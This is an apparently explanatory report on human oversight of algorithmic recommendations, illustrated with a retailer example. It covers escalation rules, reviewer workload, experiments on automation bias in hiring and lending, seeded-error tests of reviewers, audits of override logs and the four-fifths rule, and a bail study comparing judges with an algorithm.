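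Every deadline needs a next step in case it is missed. Suppose the hot-weather order reaches the store manager at 2 p.m. and has to leave at 6 p.m. If she has not answered by 4 p.m., it goes to the regional manager, who has until 5:30 p.m. If each manager independently misses one case in ten, one in 100 will reach the final default. But on a public holiday, when both are away, almost every case will.

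The default should do little harm if nobody is available to review the case. A price can stay as it is, and a job application can stay open. Rejection is a bad default for an application because the applicant would lose the chance at the job just because no reviewer was available.

Cases still open when a shift ends need a handover. In another of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a support manager starting work at 3 a.m. spends 20 minutes piecing together the night's events from 200 chat messages. Their protocol instead attaches notes to the open cases. One note is a warning that a drafted reply quotes an outdated shipping policy and that nobody should approve it as it stands.

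The escalation rule can also help decide when a second reviewer is worthwhile. If the specialist is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, even a perfect second reviewer could save at most 0.02 × L. For a price where an error costs 500 euros, that is 10 euros, less than the 15 euros for another review. At 5,000 euros, the saving could reach 100. The break-even point is:

15 ÷ 0.02 = 750 euros

The actual point is higher because second reviewers also make mistakes, and they repeat more of the first reviewer's mistakes if they see the first verdict before deciding. A second person may still be necessary when the first lacks the authority to decide alone. Shahid and colleagues describe a weighted vote for customer credits above one reviewer's limit, in which the payment is approved only when the votes in favour reach a set total.

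### Matching escalations to reviewers' time

Suppose 8 per cent of the retailer's 10,000 weekly recommendations go to a person, and each takes six minutes:

10,000 × 0.08 × 6 minutes = 80 hours

With escalation, each of the 40 managers spends two hours a week reviewing 20 doubtful cases, or six minutes per case. Checking every recommendation for one minute would take each manager more than four hours a week. Escalation therefore cuts review time by about half and gives doubtful cases six times as much attention.

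Extra triggers can quickly use up the saving. Five unrelated triggers that each flag 3 per cent of cases would together flag about 14 per cent, or 140 hours of work. The retailer should keep a trigger only if it finds enough errors to cover the cost of review. A trigger that sends 300 orders to review at 3 euros each costs 900 euros, but saves only 75 euros if it finds three errors worth 25 euros each. Seasonal peaks can also use up the saving. If 20 per cent of recommendations needed review before Christmas, each manager would spend five hours a week on them, which is longer than checking every line for a minute would take.

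Reviewers also need slack. For one reviewer who receives cases at random times, with review times that vary randomly around six minutes, a standard queueing formula gives:

average time to finish a case = 6 minutes ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

A reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time finishes a case an average of 30 minutes after it arrives. At 95 per cent, the average is two hours, which may be too late for an order that has to leave at 6 p.m.

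Saketos and colleagues show that the best threshold falls as the queue grows, because each new case delays others. In the pricing example, if adding a case to a long queue causes delays that cost 10 euros, the cost of review rises from 15 to 25 euros and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93. Their algorithm learns how reliable each confidence level is from completed reviews. An estimate that is too optimistic prevents the reviews that would correct it, which is a form of the missing-outcomes problem. The algorithm therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate until it has enough reviews. In simulations with the medical questions, treating agreement between answers as the true accuracy led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best method.

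In their model, experts always answer correctly, so a long queue delays their answers but doesn't make them less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets a reviewer's performance change with the amount of work already done, and keeps the share of cases sent to people between a lower and an upper bound. The retailer could approximate this by limiting each manager to ten escalated cases in a row and checking whether accuracy drops towards the end of each run.

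When reviewers don't have time for every case, the retailer should rank cases by the loss a review prevents per minute. An hour-long promotion review that reduces the expected loss by 250 euros saves about 4 euros a minute. A six-minute order check that reduces it by 40 euros saves nearly 7 euros a minute, so ten such checks should come first if the promotion can wait.

A slower, more accurate model might clear some cases before they reach a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a method for labelling products for online shops that first selects cases for human review within a fixed budget, then divides the rest between a direct model and a more expensive reasoning model. The retailer could instead run all 800 doubtful orders through the more accurate model first. If this cleared half of them, it would free 40 hours a week, but the retailer would have to check a sample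 of the cleared orders for errors the model had missed.

A limit on review time may also show that the system is not ready. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* caps the share of cases sent for review, chooses the review threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another. If no threshold keeps both errors and reviews within their limits, the system does not qualify to act alone, and the organisation must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The retailer would then have to employ more reviewers, improve the system or let it handle fewer products.

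Some of the hours should go to cases that no trigger selected. Reviewing a random 1 per cent of recommendations would add 100 cases and 10 hours a week, or 15 minutes for each manager. Without this sample, the retailer would have little chance of finding errors the system made with high confidence in decisions such as hiring, where the results may never show that the system was wrong. The sample should be kept even in busy weeks, when it will look like the easiest work to drop because most of its cases will be fine.

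## Testing whether reviewers really review

Sending doubtful cases to a person achieves little if that person approves every one. A reviewer with automation bias may approve a recommendation without looking at it, or may notice something odd and defer to the software anyway, and the acceptance rate doesn't reveal either problem.

Suppose 240 of a store's 250 weekly recommendations are sound and 10 are wrong. An attentive manager overrides eight of the wrong ones and two of the sound ones, while an inattentive manager overrides ten at random. Both accept 96 per cent of the recommendations, but the attentive manager lets two errors through and the inattentive one lets through nearly all ten. If a faulty data feed had made 50 recommendations wrong instead, a manager who accepted 96 per cent would have let through at least 40 errors.

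To judge a reviewer, the retailer has to know which recommendations were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that often nobody knows, especially in hiring, where a software provider and an employer may disagree about which results are fair. It concludes that expert testimony is currently the only workable way to prove automation bias. For plain errors, however, researchers and companies can create cases whose right answers they already know.

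### Experiments with recruiters and lenders

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

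One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" program that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair program no more than the generic one, and neither very closely. Even when the program graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The generic program still changed the results. Participants deciding alone favoured women, while those with the generic program favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. With the fair program, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

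Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a program's advice, because most participants would have earned more by always following it. The programs had learned from the same people the participants were judging, so their advice was probably better than it would be for new applicants. The experiment also shows that biased advice can shift outcomes even when people often ignore it. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said little to suggest that they would act as a check on their employer. They saw their role as representing the company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

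Advice had a much stronger effect in a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, which Wilson, Sim and colleagues describe in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men. The researchers matched their work histories for quality and indicated race through names and membership of student and heritage groups. Some of the simulated AI recommendations were neutral. Others favoured white or non-white candidates, either moderately or in every case.

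Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. With biased advice, they chose the favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference, and participants who thought the advice poor or unimportant could still be swayed by it.

The candidates in this experiment were equally qualified, so no single choice was a mistake and participants had no strong reason to disagree with the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which may explain part of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent. Each participant received biased advice in only two rounds, which is too few to notice a pattern. A recruiter who checks applications one at a time may be in a similar position, so individual review is a weak defence against a bias visible only in the totals.

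In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better advice makes reviewers less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive either no advice or advice from a program that was right in about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or nearly all cases, and he told those who received advice how accurate the program was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table gives approximate results for the other 32, based on his regression estimates.

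| Program's accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent program spent much less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent program. Dell'Acqua also concludes that they made worse decisions, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference between 75 and 74 per cent correct could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker program did better only when he weighted decisions by their stated confidence, and that result was of borderline statistical significance.

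Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the result for time. He notes that the descriptions of the two programs differed in more than the percentage, since one had performed "very well" and the other "well", for example. He also points to a larger effect, in which recruiters given advice that was 85 per cent accurate made decisions that were 74 per cent accurate. In every 100 applications, they must have changed about 11 more recommendations from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These recruiters may have been less attentive, but they also overrode the advice too often.

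Dell'Acqua's model explains why a sensible person might stop checking. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and a careful check costs C. She checks only if the probability that the applicant is good, given the program's advice, lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she skips every case above 90 per cent or below 10 per cent, and any errors in those cases go through. This may suit a reviewer who would lose a few euros of bonus for an error, but not an employer who would lose thousands. Raising the reward for catching errors would bring their interests closer, but it could also encourage needless overrides unless the employer penalised those as well.

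### Green's critique and the replies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such results undermine a common form of regulation. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Many let a government use an algorithm only if a person has the final say. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask.

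Green sees a second flaw in requiring human review. If the reviewer can't catch the algorithm's errors, the requirement makes the algorithm look safe without making it less harmful. Agencies then adopt systems without having to defend them, and vendors and managers can blame the front-line employee who approved the decision. Green therefore wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system.

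His examples come from courts, welfare offices and other public services, but he considers much of the analysis relevant elsewhere. Although a company has no electorate to consult, it could require the manager who wants the software to state which errors reviewers should catch and show that they do. People who gain nothing from the project, such as employee representatives, could then decide whether the evidence is good enough.

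There is some evidence that human review works when an organisation limits it, directs it at suitable cases or trains the reviewers. The vending-machine experiment shows that limiting overrides can prevent lost sales, but the researchers did not test whether workers caught more of the software's serious errors.

HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases, but a case study cannot show how much that judgement improves decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment provides better support. People did best when the algorithm left them the cases they understood, although the applicants were invented.

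The evidence for training comes from a single session. Before screening résumés, some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas, in this case race with status. They were 13 per cent more likely to select candidates whose race did not fit the stereotype for the job. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported this as a 13 per cent drop in bias, which is a broader claim. The experiment does not show whether the effect would last until the next day.

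The replies show that Green's conclusion does not hold for every form of review. Evidence about the particular reviewers, software and decisions is still necessary, and general research is a poor substitute for it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys over 100 papers on people working with AI. The tasks included loan approval, sales forecasts and a job promotion, but also prescribing medicine to aliens and counting jelly beans. Lai and colleagues warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones.

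### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A company can test its own reviewers with seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong and placed among real ones. Suppose the retailer plants 50 of them across its stores. It also selects 500 recommendations that a specialist has independently confirmed as sound. Managers catch 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject 10 of the 500 sound recommendations:

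- errors caught: 20 ÷ 50 = 40 per cent
- sound recommendations rejected: 10 ÷ 500 = 2 per cent

The retailer needs both figures, because a manager who rejected everything would catch every error. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, combines them into a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(errors caught) − z(sound recommendations rejected)

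d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.02) ≈ −0.25 − (−2.05) = 1.80

The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the curve lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is −2.05. Excel calculates it with NORM.S.INV.

The theory assumes that each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the manager, and that wrong ones look more suspicious on average. The value of d′ is the difference, in standard deviations, between how suspicious wrong and sound recommendations look on average. If d′ is zero, the manager cannot tell them apart. She rejects a recommendation when it looks more suspicious than her threshold, which can be high or low whatever her d′. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), whom *Automation Bias in the AI Act* cites, apply the same theory to overseers who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

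The table compares the result with three other possible ones.

| Result | Errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's managers | 40% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Equally perceptive, quicker to object | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| More perceptive | 80% | 2% | 2.9 |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Managers who catch 40 per cent of errors can be as good at recognising them as managers who catch 70 per cent. If the first group override only when they are very sure, because they expect trouble for overriding, more training in stock control will not help them much. Head office would do better to change how it treats overrides. Managers who guess need better information or more time.

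Catching more errors is not always worth the extra objections. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a missed error costs 25 euros and a needless rejection costs 5. Managers with a high threshold for objecting miss 12 errors and reject about 20 sound recommendations, which costs roughly 400 euros. Managers with a lower threshold miss only 6 errors but reject 98 sound recommendations, which costs 640 euros. If a missed error costs 250 euros instead, the totals are about 3,100 and 1,990 euros, so the lower threshold is better.

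When errors are rare, most of the recommendations that even a fairly perceptive manager overrides will be sound. In the same example, the managers with the high threshold reject 8 wrong recommendations and about 20 sound ones, so only 29 per cent of their overrides are justified.

With 50 seeded errors, the estimate of d′ is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.4 to 2.2. If each manager receives one seeded error a week, the 40 stores together reach 50 in less than two weeks, but a separate score for each manager would take almost a year. The retailer should therefore use the test to judge its oversight process before judging individual managers. Seeding more errors each week would produce individual scores sooner, but managers who expect frequent mistakes will look harder than they normally do.

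The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the system has made. A wrong case size or a forecast that ignores a closed road is a better test than an order for 45,000 pots of yoghurt, which anyone paying attention will notice. The retailer should report results by error type, since managers may catch nearly every misplaced zero and almost no outdated forecasts.

The retailer must make sure a seeded error never reaches a supplier, even if a manager approves it. The gateway described earlier can keep a list of seeded recommendations, hidden from both managers and the model, and block every order on it, whatever the manager decides and even if she misses the deadline. As soon as she responds, the screen reveals the test and shows her the real recommendation, so that she doesn't rearrange shifts for a delivery that isn't coming. If the gateway can't access the list, it should hold every order until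 a person has checked whether any of them are tests.

The retailer should first try this block with dummy orders, then check each day that it has intercepted every seeded error. It also has to keep the tests out of the system's training data and the ordinary adherence figures. In recruitment, invented applications are safer than false scores on real ones, because nobody can lose a job through them. Secret tests would damage trust once somebody discovered them, so managers should know that tests take place, but not when.

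The retailer can use the result to plan. If the system makes 100 serious errors a week and managers catch 40 per cent, about 60 will go through. Limits on order size and total spending have to be strict enough to contain the damage from those 60.

### Time, independent judgement and explanations

A low score may mean that managers have too little time. To test this, the retailer can give a random half of them 125 recommendations a week instead of 250, send the rest out within the autonomy limits, and compare how many seeded errors each half catches. The lending reviewer mentioned earlier, who checks 300 proposals a day, has at most 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

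Time on screen is by itself a poor measure of how carefully someone reviews. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about ten seconds longer per application with the 75 per cent program than without one, but they did not open significantly more of the applicant's information. A compulsory delay before managers can click "approve" could likewise lengthen reviews without getting managers to read more.

Asking a manager for her own figure before showing the recommendation also takes time. At 30 seconds per order, it would add just over two hours a week for all 250 orders, so the retailer might require it only for doubtful orders and a random sample. Asking her to state general principles is quicker but probably not enough. All of Gaudeul and colleagues' participants stated which characteristics they valued before they saw any applicants, and the generic program still shifted their choices. The experiment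 had no group that skipped this step, so it cannot show whether it helped.

Explanations have had mixed results. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including a plus for being a man and a minus for being a woman. This made the discrimination visible but did not stop it from influencing choices. Wilson and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation or the difficulty of the task.

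An explanation is most useful to a store manager if she can check it. "High expected demand" gives her nothing to verify. If the screen shows that the order assumes 12 bottles in the store and no local events, she can count the bottles and check for events. The retailer can test whether the added detail helps by showing each version to half the managers and comparing their d′, which measures how well they distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. A rise in acceptance alone might just mean that the explanation was persuasive.

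### What changes over months of use

Most experiments last an hour or less, while a manager may review recommendations for years. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

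The tutors found the task repetitive, even at this modest volume, and disliked not seeing whether their feedback had an effect. Near the end of the study, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with colleagues created a sense of community. The tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues attribute this to the oversight process rather than the interface. The developers had used the feedback to update the assistant only once.

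This evidence shows how oversight felt to eight people. The researchers did not measure whether the new interface helped them find more mistakes, and the task was not managerial. The complaint about unseen effects probably applies to shops too, since the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study also said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The retailer can easily provide this feedback. If a manager adds 40 pots for a festival, bringing the total to 100, next week's screen can show her that the store sold 97 and that the system has added the festival to its calendar.

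A filter that lets managers choose which orders to review needs more care, because they may pick the interesting ones and ignore routine ones such as tinned soup. They should still receive the random sample described earlier.

Reliance can also change with practice, and a short trial will miss this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the system. The paper defines four effects to measure, which the invented figures below illustrate for four groups of managers in the same week.

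| Managers' experience of the system | Orders judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Never had its advice | 70% |
| Have it for the first time | 78% |
| Have had it throughout | 74% |
| Had it throughout until now, when the retailer removed it | 64% |

- immediate effect: 78 − 70 = +8 points
- habituation effect: 74 − 78 = −4 points
- global effect: 74 − 70 = +4 points
- skilling effect: 64 − 70 = −6 points

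The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial would show a gain of 8 points, twice the retailer's long-run gain. The skilling effect is the change in people's own ability that remains when the advice disappears. Here it is negative, so managers would do worse during a system failure than if they had never used the software.

The common shortcut of choosing at random which decisions come with advice can overstate the software's benefit. The same managers make decisions with and without advice, so the advice may already have weakened their unaided work. If occasional advice weakened their skills as much as constant advice does in the example, the comparison would be 74 per cent with advice against 64 per cent without, and the software would seem to add 10 points when it really adds 4.

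Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. The retailer could run a 12-week version with 8 stores that always have the advice, 8 that never do, 12 that start in different weeks and 12 that stop in different weeks. The design separates all four effects, but its estimates are less precise than those of a simpler trial with the same number of people, and 40 stores may be too few to detect small changes.

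Their method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same. If it adapts, a fall in performance might come from careless managers or a worse model. The retailer would have to freeze the model for the trial, or give the old and new versions to random groups of managers. If the trial shows that managers are losing skill, they need regular practice at ordering without advice. They would get some of that practice from the random products they already order unaided to provide independent data.

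## Auditing decision histories for unintended patterns

Seeded errors test how managers respond to mistakes that someone anticipated. An audit of the decision log can also find unexpected patterns that no single decision reveals. For example, managers may give a sensible reason for each of 25 rejected promotions, and a problem becomes visible only when someone tallies which employees they rejected.

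The auditor first checks that the log is complete, because missing records can look like a pattern in people's behaviour. The auditor then compares managers, groups of affected people and results, and finally looks for changes over time.

### Checking that the log is complete

The auditor can compare three counts for the same week: the recommendations the system issued, the entries in the log and the orders suppliers received. Suppose the retailer's system issued 10,000 recommendations and managers overrode 1,200 of them, or 12 per cent. If a connection fault lost 200 log entries, including 150 overrides, the log would contain 1,050 overrides in 9,800 entries, or 10.7 per cent. The company-wide figure would be only slightly wrong, but if most of the lost entries came from two stores, their managers would appear to accept almost every recommendation.

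Orders without a matching recommendation also need an explanation. If a manager phones the supplier directly, the log may still show perfect adherence. Hashes reveal altered entries, but not entries the system never wrote. If the system numbers recommendations as it issues them, gaps in the numbers show which ones are missing from the log.

The auditor should separate results lost to technical faults from those nobody could have observed, such as how a rejected candidate would have done in the job.

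### Comparing managers

Even if all 40 managers had the same tendency to override, their weekly rates would differ by chance. Control limits, a tool from factory quality control, show how large such differences are likely to be. For an average override rate p and n cases per manager:

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

Limits set three standard deviations either side of the 12 per cent average are about 5.8 and 18.2 per cent, so a manager with 15 to 45 overrides is within them. These limits flag about one of the 40 managers every nine weeks by chance alone, compared with about two every week for limits of two standard deviations (7.9 to 16.1 per cent).

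False alarms increase with the number of comparisons. An auditor who checks five measures for each of 40 managers makes 200 comparisons and can expect about nine flags at two standard deviations even if nothing is wrong. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent would require limits of about 3.7 standard deviations, which would hide many real problems. Using the narrower limits and checking each flag against the next period's data is often better. By chance alone, a manager would cross the same limit in both periods only about once in 1,000 cases.

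The formula assumes that all managers face similar decisions. If managers override 18 per cent of recommendations for fresh food and 3 per cent of those for tinned food, a store with 150 fresh and 100 tinned products would have 30 overrides, or 12 per cent. A store with 220 fresh and 30 tinned products would have about 40, or 16 per cent. The auditor should compare each manager's override rate with the rate expected for that store's products. Weather and local events also affect many decisions in the same store at once, so real rates vary more than the formula predicts. Override rates from past weeks give a more realistic idea of the usual spread.

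The meaning of a flag depends on the amount of data. Over a 13-week quarter, each manager handles 3,250 recommendations, and the three-deviation limits narrow to 10.3 and 13.7 per cent, so many managers will fall outside them for harmless reasons. For promotions, there is too little data. A manager with an average override rate of 12 per cent would accept 20 recommendations in a row about 8 per cent of the time, so apparent compliance may simply reflect chance.

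A flag in either direction only gives the auditor a reason to read the cases and, if the rate is very low, to check the viewing times and seeded-error results.

### Comparing groups and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a company considers 200 employees in each of two groups for promotion. The system recommends half of each group. Managers reject some of these recommendations and promote only employees the system recommended.

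| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the system | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Recommendations that managers rejected | 10 of 100 (10%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 2.50 |
| Promoted | 90 of 200 (45%) | 75 of 200 (37.5%) | 0.83 |

The usual American test for such a gap is the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The promotions pass with a ratio of 0.83, although managers rejected recommendations for group B 2.5 times as often.

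The managers' step alone gives the same verdict, because managers approved 75 per cent of recommendations in one group and 90 per cent in the other, again a ratio of 0.83. The rule compares success rates, so a large relative difference in rejections can look small when most people succeed. A significance test shows the difference more clearly. If managers really rejected both groups at the same rate, a gap as large as that between 10 and 25 per cent would occur about once in 200 audits. The gap in final promotion rates would occur about once in eight, so an auditer who tested only the final result would probably not flag it.

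Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a difference in selection rates that satisfies the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged a group from applying. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) finds many ambiguities in how the rule is defined and used.

Small groups cause false alarms. If a company considers ten people from each of two groups, and everyone has the same 50 per cent chance of promotion, the ratio of the lower promotion rate to the higher will fall below 0.80 about 56 per cent of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* found frequent false alarms in simulations where the groups did not differ, and adding a significance test removed many of them. But a significance test on 20 people will miss most real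 discrimination. A company with small groups can read the individual cases and, if the rules and the system stayed much the same, combine several promotion rounds.

The rule's official status is changing. On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, submitted a final rule for review that would withdraw its interpretive guidance on selection procedures. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the withdrawal probably covers the guidance on identifying adverse impact, but liability under the underlying statute would remain. The calculation is a useful first check in any country, as long as nobody treats 0.80 as a boundary between fair and unfair.

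### Separating the system's bias from the managers'

When managers can only reject recommendations, the auditor can split the final ratio into two parts:

final ratio = ratio of recommendation rates × ratio of approval rates

1.00 × 0.83 = 0.83

This year the whole gap arises at the managers' step. If the system then learns from the final promotions, it may recommend 90 people from group A and 75 from group B next year. With the same rejection rates, managers would promote 81 and about 56 people:

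0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69

Half of the gap now appears to come from the software, which learned it from the managers. The auditor therefore needs to compare the software's and the managers' shares of the gap for every model version. Software suppliers' assurances cover only the software's share. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* imagines a supplier that documents selection rates for minority groups within the 80 per cent threshold, and asks whether the employer's reviewers would be bound by that definition of fairness. In the promotion example, the supplier's claim would be true but would not cover the rejections.

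A gap at the managers' step does not prove that any manager treats the groups differently. The same totals would arise if one manager approved 95 per cent of recommendations in both groups and another approved 70 per cent in both, as long as they supervised different people:

- group A: 80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.70 = 90 approved
- group B: 20 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.70 = 75 approved

If promotion rates differ between groups because managers apply different standards, the remedy would be a common standard for approving promotions. Training managers to avoid prejudice would not address the cause. The auditor can detect this by comparing the groups within each manager's decisions before combining the decisions of all managers.

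Evidence of this effect comes from the courts. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. This last result deserves some caution because the current abstract omits it.

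Managers' overrides can also reduce disparities that the system creates. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared decisions by people alone, people with an algorithm, and a calculation of what the algorithm alone would have decided. Human oversight reduced differences in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status relative to the algorithm alone. The additional investigations under the algorithm were not associated with a greater reduction in harm for these groups. An auditor who saw only that staff overrode the algorithm more often for some families might have blamed the staff for disparities that the algorithm created.

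To test the system by itself, the auditor can change a person's protected characteristics and recalculate the score. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) turns this into a procedure:

change in score = actual score − score with the privileged group's characteristics

Suppose the interview threshold is 0.60. A woman's application scores 0.58, but it scores 0.63 with "male" entered instead. The difference is −0.05, and the procedure flags the case because the two scores fall on different sides of the threshold. It then lists the flagged cases by the size of the difference and reports the average difference for each group. Since no manager takes part in the calculation, any difference must come from the software.

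The test covers only the characteristics the auditor changes. If the program never receives gender data but marks down career breaks, changing the gender entry has no effect, even if most applicants with career breaks are women. The auditor also needs a saved copy of the exact version of the program that made the decision.

*Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) proposes auditing human decisions by comparing the observed decision-maker with a desired one whose decisions would narrow the gap in outcomes. The method searches for differences between the two that people can interpret. For example, it might show that managers give too much weight to short absences, which is more useful to them than a ratio. But a person still has to decide what the desired decisions are.

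### Why raw results mislead

The next step is to compare outcomes after managers override recommendations with outcomes after they accept them. Suppose yoghurt orders miss demand by an average of 14 pots after overrides and 6 after acceptances, but managers intervened mainly in weeks with festivals, roadworks or broken refrigerators. If the original recommendations would have missed by 20 pots in those weeks, the overrides helped despite the larger average error.

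Comparing managers by their results has a similar flaw. A manager who promotes 20 of 100 candidates can limit herself to the safest, so her choices will probably do better than those of a colleague who promotes 60. She may still be worse at judging candidates. A fair comparison has to hold the promotion rate constant and account for the missing outcomes of people nobody promoted.

Companies rarely publish audits of their own overrides. One of the most detailed public examples comes from a large city in the eastern United States, where Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime after release. An algorithm gave them risk scores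 and a recommendation, which they overrode in 18 per cent of cases.

### How the bail study compared judges with the algorithm

For each judge, the researchers wanted to know how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. They could not measure this directly from the court records, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail, and the records don't show how those people would have behaved if released.

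The court assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random, so the judges dealt with comparable defendants. Lenient judges released nearly everyone, and their results could therefore indicate how the defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

The method has three steps. The first is to estimate how many defendants at or below a given risk score would commit misconduct if a judge released all of them. If three judges released 80, 90 and 95 per cent of such a group, and misconduct among those released was 12, 13 and 13.5 per cent, extending the linear trend to a release rate of 100 per cent would give 14 per cent. That is also the algorithm's misconduct rate at this cutoff, since it would release the whole group.

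The second step repeats the calculation for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each overall release rate. For example, the algorithm recommended releasing 84.5 per cent of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent among them. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 16 per cent of them committed misconduct, her choices raised the rate by 2.2 percentage points. A judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was risky, and differed only in how many people to release, would have matched the algorithm's misconduct rate at her own release rate.

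The third step counts how many judges did better than the algorithm and how many did worse, after correcting for chance variation in their results. Without that correction, a judge with a few unlucky cases would look unskilled.

By this estimate, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 42 to 97 per cent. It is consistent with the finding that 15.9 per cent of the defendants whom judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of incidents, because more people would have been free.

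Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges had other aims. The results were similar when they counted only new crimes, when they counted only missed court dates, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to produce smaller racial gaps between defendants with the same risk of misconduct, so concern for fairness does not seem to explain why the other judges did worse.

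### What marked the better judges

The judges who outperformed the algorithm seem to have differed from the other judges in how they used private information, such as notes on a defendant's circumstances. They did not override the algorithm less often. Both groups released similar proportions of defendants at each risk score and used the information available to the algorithm in almost the same way.

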